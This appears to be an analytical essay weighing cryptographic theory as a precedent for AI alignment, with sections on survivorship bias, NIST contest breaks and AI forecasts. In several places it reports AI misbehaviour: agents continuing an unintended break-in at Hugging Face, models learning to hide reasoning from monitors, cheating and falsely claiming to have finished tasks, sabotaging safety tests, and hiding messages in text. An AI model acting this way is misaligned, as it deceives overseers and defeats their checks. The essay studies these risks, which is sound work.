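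In the theorem, "harmful" means only that the attacker can compute his best strategy, which need not increase the owner's losses. If she follows her best plan, she loses at most £750 a night on average, even if the burglar has read it.

Sharing facts can take away more of the benefit. In another of their games, two players each search one of two places for treasure and split it if both find it. If only the defender knows where it is, the defender gets three-quarters of it on average. If both know, each gets half, the same as if neither knew. But in some other games, the AI system can reveal part of what it knows in a way that helps the defender and not the attacker.

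Mattsson and colleagues chose games with strictly opposed interests because they could define help and harm exactly in such games. They note that most real interactions are different.

Großmann also cites a 2025 theorem by Goldwasser and others that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Whether security thinking suits trained networks

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, and others have argued that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to trained networks. Ordinary software is brittle. Changing one letter in a program often stops it from running, and swapping two steps in how a website protects passwords can expose them. By contrast, a language model usually still works if developers double its size or training data, or remove some of its weights at random.

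Some who share this view add that security researchers get credit for a flaw only after demonstrating it, whereas alignment researchers had demonstrated very few of the failures they warned about. That complaint was fairer when they made it than it is now. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to Großmann, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident". The agents recognised that their developers did not intend the attack but continued with it. One wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

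Defenders of security thinking reply that it has little to do with brittle software. Schneier describes it as thinking about how someone could make a thing fail. His first example is a company that sells ant farms by post, where a security expert would notice that a customer could have live ants sent to somebody else.

Pope's examples are changes that developers make to improve a model, or that happen at random. Someone looking for a weakness picks the change that does the most damage, as attackers do with image classifiers. Robustness to random damage makes networks easier to build but doesn't protect them from an adversary. Some critics of security thinking also expect training to correct hidden hostile goals. If they are right, the trained system itself won't be an adversary, and developers will mainly have to worry about human attackers.

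### Finding failures in time

People who break ciphers or trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers often publish their methods. But a deceptive AI system that found a flaw in its developers' checks would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah expected people to see AI problems in advance and solve them. Mainly for this reason, he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI systems will not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. Another participant thought that very capable systems would have different kinds of problems, so smaller failures might give no warning of the larger ones.

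The attack on Hugging Face fits Shah's view better. It did limited damage, and investigators could study what went wrong, partly by reading what the agents wrote while they worked. But developers may not always have this evidence. Großmann cites research which found that training models against monitors that read their reasoning can teach the models to hide it.

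## Counting the theories that did not pay off

People who cite cryptography and number theory as precedents chose them knowing how they turned out. This risks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by its successes.

If mathematicians had worked on 200 theories and ten had proved useful in practice, the success rate would be 5%. A defender of theory could correctly name all ten, but the list would be the same if there had been 12 theories, for a rate of 83%, or 2,000, for a rate of 0.5%. Sceptics can pick cases too. Gamblers managed for thousands of years without probability theory, and central banks are centuries older than macroeconomics.

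HMAC shows that a scheme designed around a proof can end up in web browsers. But someone deciding whether to fund the next theory needs to know how often a theory leads to practical use, which means counting the failures too. Those are hard to find because people usually move on to other subjects when a theory comes to nothing.

### Hindsight and TRACES

In 1965 the US Defense Department set out to measure how much its weapons had benefited from research. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams compared 20 recent military systems with the older ones they replaced. The teams traced the improvements to 710 new ideas, of which 91% were technology and 9% science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge, with no assigned problem.

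The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, responded in 1968 with a study called TRACES. Its analysts traced five innovations, including the video recorder, the contraceptive pill and the electron microscope. They classified about 70% of the events that led to these innovations as "non-mission" research, roughly what the Defense Department called undirected.

One reason for the difference is how far back each study looked. The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War, and only ideas the older system had not used. A new missile relies on Newton's laws of motion, but so did the old one, so the teams did not count them. The TRACES analysts went back much further, and found that 70% of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

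The same choice of start date would determine who gets credit for RSA. An analyst who started in 1945 would trace it to Diffie and Hellman's article, which had a clear practical purpose, while one who started in 1600 would also credit Fermat and Euler, who had no practical purpose in mind.

The time window explains only part of the gap. About 70 of every 100 events in TRACES were non-mission. If we treat the other 30 as mission-oriented and drop events more than 20 years before the innovation, about 21 non-mission and 19 mission-oriented events remain. The non-mission share falls from 70% to 53%, still far above 0.3%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the analysts chose to trace, since an upgrade to an existing torpedo needs less new science than the first electron microscope. Each agency's study also favoured the kind of research the agency funded.

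Both studies started from working products and traced the ideas behind them, so they never counted ideas that led to no product and did not measure a success rate. They estimated what share of useful ideas came from undirected research, but a funder wants to know how much of that research becomes useful. Two ideas out of 710 could even be a good return if undirected research had received very little money.

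Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones came closer to answering the funder's question in 2017, when they connected 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites is one step away from it, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. They found that 80% of the papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent, typically in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

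The 80% figure probably overstates how often research succeeds. A chain of citations doesn't show that the inventor needed the paper at the far end, since authors also cite papers as background or out of courtesy. The figure also leaves out papers that nobody cited, which probably include many of the failures.

### Broken entries in an open contest

Cryptography has a better count. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST published 69 complete entries to its contest for encryption and signatures that can withstand quantum computers. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked how many had been broken by November 2023. He counted an entry as broken if somebody had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, and counted unclear cases as unbroken.

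| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and kept by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Some of these failures were narrow. By Bernstein's estimate, an entry called EMBLEM missed the target by only 7 bits. But researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33, and the attack on one entry ran faster than a legitimate user's software.

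Two of the failures came late and were especially embarrassing. One was SIKE, which was based on elliptic curves. Alice's secret was a route through a huge network of curves, and she published the curve at the end of it, along with some extra points that her partner needed. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to use those points to recover the route in about ten minutes on a single processor core. NIST had picked SIKE for the contest's fourth round only a few weeks earlier.

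Rainbow, a signature scheme and a finalist in the contest, disguised an easy problem as a hard one, as the knapsack scheme had. A forger had to solve a large system of equations with terms such as xy, while the signer knew a hidden structure that made them easy to solve. Also in 2022, Ward Beullens found a way to recover the private key in about 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

Bernstein compares NIST's choices with random selection. Picking 28 of the 48 surviving entries at random would have kept about seven of the twelve that later failed, and NIST kept ten. He calculates that random selection would do this badly less than 1% of the time if the failures were independent, but he points out that they weren't, because four of the ten belonged to one family and fell to the same attack. NIST may also have preferred fast schemes that were less secure, or keeping an entry may have drawn more attackers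 to it. Bernstein is not neutral, since he had entries of his own in the contest and has sued NIST for its records. But he lists every entry and every attack, so others can check the count.

The count measures how often proposed schemes turn out to be insecure. It doesn't measure how often theory is useless, because designers can sometimes repair a broken scheme, and a secure one may never be used. By March 2025, NIST had chosen five of the 69 entries for its standards, or 7%, but it only ever wanted a few.

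The count also doesn't show that contests are a bad way to choose algorithms. Bernstein (2024) can think of many more failures among algorithms selected without a contest, but finds surprisingly little research that systematically compares the risks. He has a similar complaint about the dispute over provable security. Supporters offer anecdotes about attacks that a proof would have prevented, and critics list proven schemes that failed, but they don't count how many unproven schemes failed or how many schemes of each kind there were.

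### Theory that served other theory

Some of cryptography's failures never reached a standards contest. The pairings on elliptic curves that made email addresses usable as public keys also let three people agree on a secret key after each publishes a single message. Ten people would need a multilinear map that combines nine hidden numbers, whereas a pairing combines two. In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed the first plausible candidate. Others soon followed, and theorists built many schemes on these candidates. Within about three years, attackers had broken the key exchange based on each main candidate.

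Whether the work on multilinear maps counts as a failure depends on when you judge it. The maps were the basis for the first plausible way to obfuscate any program, and ARC later used obfuscation to show that some backdoors have no efficient defence. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built obfuscation from better-studied assumptions. A theorist could therefore call the whole effort a success, although this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for products.

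Rogaway spent much of his career getting cryptographic theory into use. In his 2015 essay *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, he distinguished "crypto-for-security" from "crypto-for-crypto", which is done for its own sake, and complained that too much academic work was of the second kind. His objection was partly moral, because he wanted cryptographers to do more against mass surveillance. This is one insider's judgement, not a measured success rate, but it is a reason to doubt that cryptographic theory generally ends up in products.

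### How defenders of theory reply

Defenders can accept a low success rate and argue that a few large successes outweigh many failures. Project Hindsight illustrates their point, because it counted the transistor as one event, the same as a minor improvement. In the invented example, if each of the 200 theories cost $5 million and each of the ten successes was worth $1 billion, the successes would be worth ten times the total cost.

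This is a good argument for funding many kinds of theory at once. It is weaker for alignment, which has only a handful of programmes, most of them addressing the same problem. If ten programmes each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. But they may well fail together, like the four related entries in NIST's contest. If all ten needed an exact definition of deception and nobody could find one, ten programmes would be little better than one.

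Worst-case alignment research could be worth a lot of money even if it had only a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Experiments on current models could be too, so a funder would have to compare the two, and the history of cryptography gives no figure for either.

Another reply is that nobody can separate useful theory from useless theory in advance, so society has to fund both. Hardy's remarks about number theory support this, and so does the attack on SIKE. Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem about elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before SIKE existed. NIST's experts also did poorly at predicting something much narrower than usefulness.

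If this reply is right, though, funders can't tell which theories will be useful, so they have no more reason to support alignment theory than knot theory. The reply is also too pessimistic about cryptography, where attackers found 21 of the 33 known failures during the first round, which lasted little more than a year. They could do so because NIST had specified what would count as a break. Alignment researchers can discard some ideas just as quickly by telling a failure story, as Christiano does, but they have no comparable rule for deciding when a story is good enough.

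Finally, defenders can argue that the failures of pure mathematics are irrelevant, because cryptographers had a specific goal and so should have succeeded more often. Project Hindsight offers some support for this. It found that 61% of its events aimed to meet a specific system requirement, and that more than 85% of the technological ones came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. Ideas from directed basic research took about nine years to reach a system, while some from undirected research took 20 or more.

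But these percentages have the same gap as before, since the teams didn't count the directed projects that failed. Aiming at a target plausibly helps, but attackers broke almost half the entries in NIST's contest, even though all of them aimed at the same exact target. Alignment theorists also have a target, but they can't yet state it exactly. Their chances may be better than those of someone who proves theorems for pleasure, but worse than those of a cryptographer with a finished definition.

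### What a fair count would need

A fair count starts with a list of programmes drawn up before the outcomes were known. Bernstein's study is a good model. NIST had published the 69 entries in 2017, so he could not leave out an inconvenient one, and he stated his rule for what counts as broken. He also explains that the count has to wait, because anyone who selects only unbroken schemes will appear to have a perfect record on the day of the selection, and the mistakes come to light later.

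To do the same for worst-case research, a historian could take every grant that one agency awarded in theoretical computer science in 1985. People who did not know the outcomes would sort the grants by whether the researchers had aimed for worst-case guarantees. Others would then find out which results had reached a product by a fixed date, how much those products mattered, and whether the engineers had needed the theory. The remaining grants would serve as the comparison group. If 5% of the projects in each group found a use, the success of cryptography would give no reason to prefer worst-case work.

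A similar study of the entries submitted to NIST would be quicker. It would sort them by whether their designers had a worst-case proof, then compare how often attackers broke the entries in each group. That would test how well such proofs predict security, though proving something about lattices is very different from making an AI system safe.

Alignment theory is too young for a historical count, but researchers could start a list now. It could include debate, ARC's work on estimating rare failures, and Guaranteed Safe AI, with each group stating what it expects to achieve and by when. ARC's 2021 forecast about eliciting latent knowledge shows how specific these statements need to be. The proposals for eliciting it failed but taught the researchers more about the problem, and whoever draws up the list would have to decide in advance whether such a result counts as a success.

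## How long theory takes and how long alignment has

A theory for making AI systems safe helps only if it is ready before dangerous systems are. Cryptographers have taken from a few years to several decades to turn an idea into something people use, while some forecasters now expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027.

### From a stated goal to wide use

Before people can rely on a new cryptographic idea, somebody has to define the goal exactly, find a construction that meets it, make the construction efficient and get others to adopt it. The dates below are approximate, and those for wide use are partly a matter of judgement.

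| Idea | Goal stated | Definition | First construction | Practical version | Wide use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 1996 | 1999 | 7 |
| Differential privacy | 1977 | 2006 | 2006 | 2008 | 2016 | 39 |
| Lattice encryption | 1996 | Existed since 1984 | 1997 | 2016 | 2024 | 28 |
| Secure multiparty computation | 1982 | 1990s | 1986 | 2008 | About 2019 | 37 |
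| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 1985 | 1986 | 2013 | 2016, in cryptocurrency | 31 |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 1978 | 1984 | 2009 | 2016 | 2024, in limited forms | 46 |

HMAC was quick because internet engineers already wanted to authenticate messages with hash functions, and its inventors built it from parts the engineers had. For most of differential privacy's 39 years, researchers lacked the right definition. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics should let nobody learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without them. The smoking study from the section on differential privacy violates this rule. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful statistics can satisfy Dalenius's rule, and the definition she helped write is weaker.

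### Three ideas that took decades

Secure multiparty computation lets people calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol earn $41,000, $52,000 and $36,000 and want to know their average salary. Each writes their salary in thousands, so Alice's is 41, and splits it into three random-looking parts that add up to it if you ignore multiples of 1,000. Each person keeps one part and gives one to each of the other two.

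| | Alice holds | Bob holds | Carol holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Alice's 41 | 700 | 150 | 191 |
| Parts of Bob's 52 | 330 | 905 | 817 |
| Parts of Carol's 36 | 88 | 640 | 308 |
| Total, ignoring multiples of 1,000 | 118 | 695 | 316 |

They announce only the totals, which add up to 1,129, so the salaries add up to 129 and the average is $43,000. Each person has seen only one part of anyone else's salary, and one part by itself is a random number.

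In 1982 Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. By 1987 theorists had methods for keeping the inputs private in any calculation a computer can do, though they settled on a definition of security only in the 1990s. The first large-scale use came in 2008, when about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet. Their bids could have revealed their finances to the only company that bought their beet, so the computers set the price using bids that had been split up, like the salaries above.

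A zero-knowledge proof lets Alice convince Bob that a statement is true without telling him anything else. Suppose her secret number is 100, and she claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 301 when divided by 3,233.

1. Alice picks a random number, say 70, squares it and sends Bob the remainder, 1,667.
2. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for her random number and checks that the square of 70 leaves 1,667.
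3. If it lands tails, he asks for the remainder of 70 × 100, which is 534. He checks that 534² leaves the same remainder as 1,667 × 301, which is 652.

Anyone who could answer both questions could work out the secret from the two answers. A cheat who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for only one question, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. Bob learns nothing about the secret, because he could have written a convincing record of the exchange by himself, choosing the coin toss and the answer first and then calculating Alice's opening message.

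Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff published the definition of zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, and within about a year others had extended the idea to every statement that has an efficiently checkable proof. Researchers did not have a practical tool for general programs until 2013. Three years later, the cryptocurrency Zcash used such proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom, or how much.

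Fully homomorphic encryption lets a company calculate with data it cannot read. Plain RSA allows this for multiplication. With the small key from earlier sections, 65 encrypts to 2,790 and 2 encrypts to 1,752. Multiplying the ciphertexts and dividing by 3,233 leaves a remainder of 3,017, which decrypts to 130, the product of 65 and 2. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a scheme could allow every calculation, which requires addition as well as multiplication. For thirty years nobody knew whether this was possible.

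In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to run arbitrary computations on encrypted data. His ciphertexts contain small errors, as in lattice encryption, and each operation makes the errors larger until decryption fails. To prevent this, Gentry encrypted the private key and ran the decryption program on the encrypted data, which produces a fresh ciphertext with a smaller error. In an early implementation, each refresh took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes. By 2016 researchers had reduced this to less than a tenth of a second. Since 2024 Apple's phones have used a limited form of encrypted computation to look up unknown callers without revealing the number to the server.

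These lags partly reflect slow computers and a lack of customers. Cryptocurrencies, which gave people a strong reason to use zero-knowledge proofs, did not exist until 2009. AI developers already want safer systems, so they might adopt a good method sooner.

But urgent changes can take a long time. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by the Harvard theorist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, gives the example of MD5, an old hash function. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Barak also notes that airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100, and writes that AI safety does not have that long.

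### How far alignment theory has got

The main programmes in alignment theory are young by these standards.

| Programme | Began | Age in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's theory of ideal agents | 2014, with its first technical agenda | 12 | Some definitions, no method for real systems |
| Debate | 2018 | 8 | Theorems for idealised debaters, small experiments |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2021 | 5 | No exact definition |
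| ARC's estimates of network behaviour | 2022 | 4 | Methods for simple networks with random weights |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | 2024 | 2 | A framework, with methods only for narrow systems |

Zero-knowledge proofs were also a collection of theorems with few practical uses eight years after they were introduced, so the lack of products is weak evidence about whether these programmes will succeed. The programmes' lack of definitions is more worrying, because four of the six cryptographic ideas had a suitable definition from the start or within about six years of somebody stating the goal.

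### Forecasts of the time left

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), one of the regular forecasts published by the AI Futures Project, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

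Three months later the forecasters changed their minds by much more, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

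In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave a 2027 arrival less than a 4% chance. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI systems will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

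Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind this change. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

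Benchmark problems are also tidier than those in real research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems managing much shorter tasks than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures have at least doubled since March, so they support Naam's claim about current ability better than they support the idea that alignment has a lot of time.

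In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026), though its definition may be easier to meet than that of a superhuman researcher.

Wider surveys give much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful desk tasks, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that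 happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date among people with strong forecasting records is 2047.

Answers to such surveys depend heavily on the question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098.

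Experts have also underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that people with strong forecasting records had been further off than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These errors are a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but 18 months is too short a period to tell by how many years.

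### Which delays would fit

The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is a sensible deadline for theory, even if that system is not yet dangerous. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that misaligned AI systems in charge of research could train misaligned successors and sabotage the tests meant to detect the misalignment. The next table shows which of the six cryptographic delays would fit before each date, for a programme that starts now and for one that started in 2018, as debate did.

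| Milestone | Date | Years from the end of 2026 | Fits if work starts now | Fits if work started in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project | 2027 | Up to 1 | None | HMAC |
| Automated AI researcher, OpenAI's target | March 2028 | 1¼ | None | HMAC |
| AGI, experts' one-in-four date | 2039 | 13 | HMAC | HMAC |
| AGI, experts' median | 2050 | 24 | HMAC | HMAC, lattice encryption, zero-knowledge proofs |
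| AGI, experts' three-in-four date | 2065 | 39 | All but homomorphic encryption | All six |

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, a theory begun today would not be ready in time even if it developed as fast as the fastest cryptographic precedent. Debate has had as much time as HMAC needed, but it has not reached the same stage. Even if the experts' median forecast is right, a new programme would have to move faster than five of the six precedents.

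### What AI systems could speed up

These comparisons assume that theorists will work at the same speed as before. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. If AI systems can find proofs in large numbers, some of the stages could become much shorter.

Such a system would have helped most with homomorphic encryption. Cryptographers knew what they wanted for about 25 years before Gentry found a construction, and they took another seven to make it fast. The system would have saved much less time on differential privacy, where people spent 29 years without the right definition and eight getting from a practical version to wide use. Proofs can help with definitions too. If somebody had proved in 1978 that Dalenius's goal was impossible, statisticians might have started looking for a better one decades earlier,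 though they would still have had to recognise it when they found it.

Individual speed-ups also shrink across a whole organisation. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's measured progress only doubled. If alignment theory went 12 times as fast, the 28 years that lattice encryption took would become a little over two, compared with 14 if it went twice as fast.

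### Research that is hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. One fuzzy task is deciding whether we can learn anything about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small one, and people may be consistently wrong about this.

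One measure in alignment research is how much a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers and 80% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%. The measure is then 15/20, or 75%. AI agents can run experiments day and night to raise this number, but someone still has to judge whether a high number means that people could supervise a system smarter than themselves, and no current experiment settles that.

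Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, the plan could end in a confident but mistaken safety assessment. Training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

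Combining correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one model are likely to share such assumptions.

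Human researchers make these errors too, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much worse AI agents would be. They do cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Reviewers can now catch this kind of cheating fairly easily, but they may not be able to when the task is to judge a safety argument.

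The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He wants developers to start with the alignment research they can check by experiment or formal proof, have AI systems do a huge amount of it, and use the results to get better at checking conceptual work. He thinks this has a real chance of working, and that building an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers is easier than building an aligned superintelligence directly. He concedes that people already disagree about which alignment research is good, and that there may not be enough time even with such a system.

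Companies are already automating research, but people still make most of the fuzzy decisions. Anthropic says its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction.

### Theory as preparation for automated researchers

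Some people think theory is worth doing now because they expect AI systems to do most of the proving. An AI system can search for a proof only after somebody has stated the theorem, so on this view human theorists should turn vague worries into exact problems, as the definition of semantic security did for cryptographers. A theorist who defined deception well enough for a computer to check proofs about it could have thousands of AI agents search for those proofs at once.

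The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Bowkis and his co-authors work, funds this kind of theory through its Alignment Project. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the project's research agenda, lists open problems. One, which follows from ARC's game about backdoors, is to find a natural class of functions in which a defender can detect backdoors efficiently even though no efficient program can learn the class from examples. Apart from the word "natural", this problem is stated precisely enough to give to an AI system. Another is whether models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which would defeat people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning. The strongest known methods need longer calculations than a language model can usually do internally, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them.

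Barak doubts that an automated scientist will solve the field's problems. He expects companies to deploy powerful agents widely before anyone has a superhuman safety researcher, which would leave no quiet period in between for solving alignment. He also expects safety to come from many layers of defence instead of a single idea, and wants developers to devote a fixed share of their computing power to it throughout. If he is right, even a theorem that arrives in time may be of little use unless engineers have already built something it can be applied to.

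### Slowing development

Developers could also make more time by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

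Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying, on his own behalf, that there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The article calls such short timelines an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. According to Zvi, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

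A two-year pause would be too short for most theory. Five of the six ideas in the table took decades. HMAC went from publication to an internet specification in about a year, but no alignment programme is that close to use. Developers could use the two years to run experiments and improve monitoring and security. The pause would help theorists more if it came after AI systems could do reliable mathematical work but before they became dangerous, though nobody knows whether there will be such a period.

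### Betting on a longer wait

A project that needs another 24 years can help only if AGI is at least that far away. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that AGI then comes by 2050 gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and so about a 60% chance that it does not arrive by then. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, and the experts' recent record suggests that 60% is too high.

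Suppose a funder puts the chance at 20% instead. A project that needs the full 24 years must then do five times as much good, if it finishes in time, as an equally expensive project that would be ready in any case. That is possible if experiments already have plenty of money and very few people work on theory. Zvi, who takes the short forecasts seriously, warns against both plans that assume AI will take until after 2027 and plans that fail if it does.

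Projects that produce something useful early are less risky. For example, Dinur and Nissim warned in 2003 against giving overly exact answers, and anyone publishing statistics could act on that warning three years before differential privacy was defined.
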